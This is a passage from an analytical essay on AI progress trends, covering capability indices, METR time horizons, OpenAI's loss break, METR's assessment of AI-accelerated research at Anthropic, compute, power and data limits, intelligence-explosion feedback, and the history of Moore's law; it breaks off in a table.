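Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models described progress best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line described progress best.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This leaves future growth very uncertain, because a one-time change of pace and a hyperbola can look similar over two years and then diverge completely. The reasoning split also depends on a distinction that forecasters did not have in June 2024, three months before OpenAI announced o1, so it is more useful for explaining what happened than as a method for predicting it at the time.

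The acceleration may also be limited mostly to mathematics and programming, where RL works best, since the three measures that sped up consist largely of tasks in those fields. Progress on WeirdML may have continued at its old pace because developers had not used RL to train models to work under such tight limits. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

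It is also uncertain when the trends accelerated. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in the time horizon by 40% in October 2024. A 40% acceleration would cut a seven-month doubling time to five months, so the later fall to 3.6 months would require a further acceleration.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

Loss has an advantage over both measures because models don't run out of text to predict. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. On 24 November 2026, two days after Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted them for 13 models against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.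 Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline between four and ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

By the equation for dL/dt, if k and the reducible loss stay about the same, L can fall seven times as fast only if g is seven times as large. Suppose OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing 12-fold a year before the break, the product of the fourfold and threefold rates above. It would then have had to grow more than ten-million-fold a year afterwards, which is impossible. If it instead grew 12-fold a year after the break, it had grown only about 1.4-fold a year before. So much of the break is probably due to how slowly OpenAI's pretraining had been improving before it. This calculation assumes a single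 power law and a fixed mix of training text, and a change in either could account for part of the difference.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives a history that fits. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Another five or six months passed before GPT-6.2, which left time for a further large training run. gw considers this backlog the explanation that others have to beat.

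OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of about 0.057 a year. If the company was mainly catching up on a backlog, its pace should drop back towards that average once the backlog is cleared. That would still be more than twice the pace before the break.

Another possible cause is AI-assisted research, to which METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR thinks the pace may have picked up for several reasons but has probably stayed high mainly because of AI automation. METR said that much of the redacted evidence behind this judgment had more than one plausible interpretation. If AI gives OpenAI's researchers similar help, their models' losses should fall faster too.

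Anthropic's losses are some evidence against AI-assisted research as the main cause of OpenAI's break. If such research had caused a sharp break by itself, the break should be easiest to see at Anthropic, where the evidence of such research is strongest. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text.

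The break could also be partly an artefact of measuring loss on code, as Toby Ord suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Raschka expects some of the coming gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include, which would lower loss on code more than it improved the model in general. The change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens is a less likely explanation, because it came with GPT-4o, almost two years before the break.

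Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute in place of dates. That plot would distinguish between several of these explanations. If all 13 models lay on one smooth curve, the break would have come from using more compute. If the 2026 models fell well below the earlier curve, the gap would have to come from better methods or a change in the training text.

### One speed-up at each company

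The ECI frontier combines companies whose progress changed at different times. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's ongoing page of notes, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Its models began improving roughly twice as fast, overtook the others, and so became the frontier. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. People attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused both, and that it reached Anthropic later.

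Epoch AI's scores broadly support the timing of Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which model ends the second period. If the period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the increase is only about 16 points a year.

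dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found something similar after redrawing METR's graph of Anthropic's internal scores in several ways. METR had drawn a steeper line through the recent models, at 29 points a year. But a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also matched the data well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, and this alternative includes both. The distinction matters for forecasts, since a jump happens once while a steeper slope keeps adding to the gains.

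The RL explanation also has a gap. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reasoning training, in February 2025. So either the company scaled this training up only months later, or something else caused the speed-up.

### Why the ECI shows no break in 2026

If pretraining at OpenAI improved so much faster in 2026, capability scores should arguably have started rising faster at the same time, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break. On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Both abilities raise benchmark scores, because the benchmarks in both indices let models write as much as they need. The balance between these abilities has changed over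 time in OpenAI's models.

Suppose a score rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the earlier year, 12 points might come from better use of tokens and 2 from better prediction. In the later year, the split might be 4 and 10. The trend in loss would then break sharply even though the score kept rising at the same rate.

This idea requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. The timing need not be a coincidence, because a company with limited staff and computing power may have shifted effort from RL back to pretraining. Ivanov's study of open-weight models also found that about half of their progress came without any improvement in prediction. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. Nobody has yet tested it, for instance by comparing OpenAI's models under a fixed limit on output tokens.

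### Units that may not be equal

To say that progress is exponential or slowing, you need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of progress. A degree Celsius, for example, is the same difference in temperature at 10 degrees as at 90. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability works this way. In the ECI, the size of each step depends on the logistic curve that Epoch assumes for every benchmark. With α at 1, a rise in a benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve could fit the scores equally well but space the models differently.

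Measuring capability in minutes leads to strange conclusions, even though minutes look like a more natural unit. METR measured horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. If capability is proportional to the horizon, those ten weeks added more capability than all earlier AI research. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so that each doubling of the horizon is a roughly equal step in difficulty. METR's own engineers did some tasks from their daily work about ten times faster than the people METR hired, but it would be odd to call the engineers ten times as capable. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed. The same results therefore form a fairly straight line over time when plotted as scores and an exponential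 curve when plotted as minutes.

Epoch AI's half-yearly record scores show how much this matters. Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, and its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. The last column therefore doubles with every 4 ECI points, with June 2024 set to 1.

| Date | Record holder | ECI | Gain in points | ECI as doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | – | 1 |
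| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 9 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 | 21 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.6 | 77 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 278 |

Measured in ECI points, progress across these five models was fastest in late 2024, but measured in doublings, each half-year from 2025 on added more than the whole period before it. The conversion rate of 4 points per doubling is also very rough, since GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both score about 150 on ECI, although METR gave Opus 4.5 a much longer horizon.

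Changing an axis's scale doesn't change which model is better or when a model first passed a given level, so a forecaster can ask when AI will reach a certain level without settling what the units mean. The units affect the answer only if the forecaster assumes that the trend will stay straight on a particular axis. A straight line in ECI points is an exponential curve in the last column, so someone who extends both correctly gets the same date from each. But two forecasters who draw straight lines on different axes will get different dates from the same data.

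Lewis also thinks the acceleration of 2024 may come from the scales themselves. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and its trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. WeirdML, where Epoch found no acceleration, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon both show the acceleration partly because they share a distortion.

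In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how human time converts into difficulty for AI. The results showed a distortion in METR's scale, because 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have seemed to improve faster as their horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

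However, a distortion like this can't explain everything. It should bend every company's curve at the same score, but Anthropic's does not bend where OpenAI's did. Anthropic's best ECI score rose by about 11.5 points a year up to October 2024, when it reached 134, and by about 13.5 a year over the next eleven months. OpenAI's progress accelerated sharply over the same range of scores. Lewis could reply that new benchmarks favour particular models, and that OpenAI's early reasoning models gained most from the shift towards reasoning. The fall in METR's doubling time to 3.6 months is harder to attribute to a distortion, because it came when the leading models had time horizons well past 30 minutes, where Fithian finds the conversion close to linear.

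### How steady the slope has been

In January 2026, before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she went higher in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was already about half her year-end forecast. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative, although she did not treat the measurement as exact.

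Unlike a constant in a physical law, the pace of AI progress has changed more than once since 2023, and the clear changes have been increases. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to month-long tasks would take a little over two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, but just over one year if it doubles every 3.6 months. A forecaster in early 2026 could have reached either estimate, depending on which part of the same series they extended.

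Whether a faster pace lasts depends on what caused it. A company can introduce large-scale RL or clear a backlog of pretraining work only once, so a pace that depends on those changes should eventually ease, while one that depends on AI doing research could keep rising as the AI improves. So far there is little sign of a slowdown, and a forecaster who relied on the old slope would have predicted dates that were too late. But people steepened the slope by changing how much they spent and how they trained models, and their choices could also flatten it.

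## What keeps the inputs growing

The growth rate of effective compute, g, depends on how much companies spend, how many chips and how much electricity they can get for the money, how much text exists, and how quickly researchers find better methods.

### Money and chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from spending, with the cost of training a leading model rising 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar spent on AI chips has also risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives a little over fivefold.

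Part of the extra spending has gone on longer training runs. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. A developer who trains for over a year competes with others who started later, with better chips and methods. If nothing else changed, this would cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

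AI companies have so far been able to pay for more chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Revenue has grown at similar rates. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 its annualised growth was eightfold. The spending therefore depends less on investors' patience than it would if revenue were flat.

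The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading developers have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, rising from a quarter to the whole supply in two years. Epoch AI expects their compute growth to follow chip production more closely once they hold a much larger share. They also need chips to serve their customers, whose demand seems to be growing much faster than supply.

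Making chip production grow faster would be expensive. The world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. If supply grows 2.5-fold and performance per dollar improves by 49% each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. After five years it would reach about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year.

### Electricity and a forecast from 2024

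In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. It counted chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time.

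| Constraint | Expected supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training runs because each training step has to finish before the next one starts. So beyond a certain point, adding chips no longer makes a run much faster.

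Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that electricity would run short first. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times the compute, and so 5,000 times the power if nothing else changed. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States had about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the main difficulty was getting several gigawatts to one place. The country's most recent power stations of over 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build.

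Data centres have grown quickly since then. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at 40% of its peak speed with the less precise arithmetic, it could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Training runs would not reach that size until mid-2028 if they followed the fourfold trend. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. Developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, so they still have time to build larger ones before 2030. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also concluded that scaling was likely to continue through 2030.

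It's less clear whether training runs have kept up with the trend. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was about three times what the fourfold trend implied when xAI released it in July 2025. By late 2026 the trend had passed 10²⁷ FLOP, and Epoch lists no run that large. Its list may well be missing larger runs, since developers rarely publish their compute.

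Electricity could still become the tightest limit. In the 2024 study, Epoch found that chips had become about 28% more energy-efficient each year. If that continues while the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's new chips will need about twice as much electricity as those sold a year earlier. Epoch had projected that the power capacity of American AI data centres would grow by only 47% a year.

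### Text

Text limits growth less than it seems to, because the compute it can support rises with the square of the amount of text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. At the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, total compute is C ≈ 0.3D², so doubling the text supports four times the compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the indexed web, which Epoch AI estimated at 500 trillion words in 2024.

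But developers no longer follow that advice. They train smaller models on more text, because a smaller model of the same quality costs less to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models use up to 100 times as much text for their size as Chinchilla's ratio implies. At 100 times that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 8 quadrillion tokens, and a run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would use up the 400 trillion tokens at the low end of Epoch's range.

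Text is already scarce under pessimistic assumptions. Developers can respond by repeating text, adding images and video, or training larger models on less text per parameter, though these models cost more to run. They can also train on synthetic data, which AI models generate. Patel and Han did not test how well synthetic data works, but they call the question crucial because pretraining progress would slow if it works badly. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

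### Better methods

Patel and Han wanted to know how much of the progress in pretraining came from better text and how much from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, improvements in text between 2019 and 2025 were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 the collections covered far more of the web, and their makers had trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text. The gains from text and recipes were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

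That is well below the threefold a year in the estimates Ord cites. One reason may be that Patel and Han tested only public methods, but the size of their models probably matters more, because many improvements that help little at small scale help a lot at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. In his example, a new model design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Han think that the main value of better designs has been to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable on very many chips. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps large models less, because large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

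Efficiency growth depends partly on hardware growth, because a method that helps only at 10²⁷ FLOP is of little use to a developer who never trains a model at that scale.

The size of the final training run is also a poor measure of what drives progress. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of the figure for Grok 4. GPT-4 used about a twelfth of 10²⁶ FLOP, by the lower of the estimates Aschenbrenner quotes. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, twelve times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about 36%, which is very unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4 and a model such as Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who argues that abilities will keep growing because training runs keep growing fivefold a year has therefore picked the wrong cause, at least for Anthropic.

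Compute may still drive progress through the experiments in which researchers find better methods. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed with standard 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Much of the remaining spending goes to serving customers, but some of it funds these experiments.

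### If hardware growth slows

Effective compute grows by the product of hardware growth and efficiency growth. If hardware grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. If hardware growth fell to 1.5-fold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. Hardware growth could fall that far if spending stayed flat, because chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year. The last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow by five orders of magnitude, the gain Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027.

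| Hardware growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to gain a factor of 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 4.6 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 5.7 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 7.7 |
| 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 10.5 |

When hardware growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold, the wait lengthens by about two-thirds, or three years. The effect is fairly mild for such a large cut because methods keep improving. The last row is probably more realistic for a long slowdown, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than planned and would lose the gains that appear only at larger scale. But AI could speed up the search for better methods.

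### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up this search comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but it received free use of Anthropic's models.

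METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, based partly on the company's AECI scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

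The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. Another possible explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic started large-scale RL later than OpenAI. Either explanation would make the acceleration less likely to continue by itself, because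 compute costs money and a company can introduce large-scale RL only once.

Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to METR, the company said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a plausible reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

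In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, supposes that hardware and better methods each contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If hardware growth stays the same, the contribution from methods has to triple to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

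Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra compute, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

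More compute for experiments would lower these figures a lot. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but about 4.2 times if experiment compute doubles.

The amount of code merged is a more direct measure of what researchers produce, but it is also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

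### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

AI can speed up research without causing a runaway process. METR (2026) distinguishes whether feedback exists from whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better methods then give a company more or better AI researchers, who find more methods, but each new idea is harder to find than the last.

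Davidson explains that in many models the outcome depends on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency, which doubles the rate of research, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. More generally, in the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long and the growth rate keeps rising, while if r is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer and the growth rate keeps falling.

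The case for compounding is that measured efficiency has grown fast enough, relative to research inputs, to put r above 1. Methods that help only at large scale weaken this case, because the measurements come from years when compute was growing. Davidson gives another invented example. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶, a 3.3-fold gain. At the smaller scale of its 2025 model, the new methods give only a 2.5-fold gain. Because growth rates are logarithms, using the smaller gain lowers r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9.

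Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much. He asks the companies to publish data that would test this. Cotra also takes compounding seriously, and writes that a naive extrapolation of it implies superintelligence within a year.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks returns to research diminish sharply, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. He says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

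When Naam wrote in September 2026, he also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment makes it harder to argue that research isn't accelerating, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the strength of the feedback. With r at 0.5, AI could still double the pace of research for a while before harder problems cancelled the gain. To tell a temporary speedup from runaway acceleration, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after Anthropic's extra compute and RL training have had their effect, and one year of data is too short for that.

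*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a condition that r leaves out, which is how long each trip around the loop takes. If each generation of AI took half as long to develop as the one before, starting at six months, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If no generation could take less than a month, at most twelve would fit. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not approach infinity at a fixed date.

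Thorstad's view that claims of sustained rapid growth need strong evidence also applies to r. Researchers have estimated r only for years in which money, staff and compute were all growing quickly. It could fall as ideas become harder to find, so even a reliable estimate above 1 today would not show that the acceleration could continue through several more tenfold gains.

The feedback matters for the dated claim, though, even if it never sustains itself. Suppose hardware growth falls to 1.5-fold a year but AI doubles the exponential growth rate of efficiency, from threefold to ninefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 12-fold in the table. But a shortage of chips would also make ninefold growth harder to achieve, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas.

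## Moore's law: how it was kept up and how it bent

The 49% yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar continues a trend more than sixty years old, commonly known as Moore's law. Writers on AI often cite it as proof that exponential progress can last for decades. The trend has lasted, but its pace halved, some of its benefits stopped, and each step took more work than the one before.

### A forecast from five points

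Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, pieces of silicon that carry several transistors (tiny electrical switches) and other components. He explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that adding components to a simple chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and packaging. But past a certain number, so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. The number with the lowest cost per component was then about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

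Moore drew his line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, the earliest of which was a single transistor, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Yet by 1975 Intel, which he had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. His forecast of thousandfold growth was off by only a factor of two, as the lithography expert Chris Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

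In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the trend into three factors. Yearly doubling since 1959 implied that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold. The area of the largest chips had grown 20-fold, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for 640-fold growth. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less space between components. But Intel's new memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could add only one more factor of four.

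Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel soon abandoned that type of memory chip because it made too many errors, but the forecast held for microprocessors, the chips that run programs, whose component counts doubled roughly every two years for decades.

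### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out why in 1974. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by s, and divide its voltage by s too:

- Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of s.
- It switches s times as fast, because the charge that has to move falls by s² while the current falls only by s.
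- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by s³.
- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses 1/s² as much.
- The same area holds s² times as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

When s is 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gets no hotter. Each switch uses about a third as much energy.

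Chip makers followed these rules only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review, describe how the industry kept the voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. It could afford to because it had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. Voltage then fell in step with transistor size, to around 1.3 volts. Even so, power per unit of area rose 30-fold over the whole period, mostly because designers pushed clock speeds up faster than the transistors themselves were speeding up. (A chip's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second.)

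Leakage eventually stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor switches on when its input passes a threshold voltage, but some current leaks through below the threshold because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross. Leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In the figures Horowitz and colleagues use, lowering the threshold by 0.16 volts multiplies leakage by about 100. The scale of the effect is kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. None of these shrinks with the transistor. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and lowering the supply voltage while the threshold stays fixed slows the transistor.

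If transistors shrink by a factor of s but the voltage stays fixed, the energy per switch falls only by s instead of s³. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area and running them 1.4 times as fast then doubles the heat from each square millimetre, so designers gave up the extra speed. Intel's processors went from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3,800 in 2004, more than a 200-fold increase. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz, and only in short bursts.

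Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not scale. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, people in the industry knew about this limit long before it mattered but were much less sure whether anyone would find a way around it.

### More transistors, working in parallel

Chip makers found a partial way around the stall in clock speeds. Two circuits running at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed, and because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, the pair uses less energy. From about 2005, chip makers used their extra transistors to add processor cores, each able to run its own part of a program. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows transistor counts still on their exponential line more than a decade after clock speeds had stalled.

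Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's scaling rules, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. That is true if all the transistors switch at full speed, but chip makers kept adding transistors after 2005 by holding clock speeds down and leaving parts of the chip idle.

Parallel chips help only when software can divide up the work, as the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, even unlimited cores can make it at most 20 times faster. Many ordinary programs have sequential parts like this. Training a neural network is much easier to divide because it consists largely of independent multiplications, so it could take advantage of parallel chips, which were still improving.

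Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the training speed of Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip from 2026, as 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If its clock runs at about 2,000 megahertz, as in earlier Nvidia chips, Rubin does about 17 million operations per clock tick.

### Five quantities in 2025 and 2026

People use "Moore's law" for several trends that once moved together and no longer do.

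| Quantity | Earlier pace | Position in 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled yearly until 1975, then about every two years | 336 billion in Rubin, on two pieces of silicon in one package |
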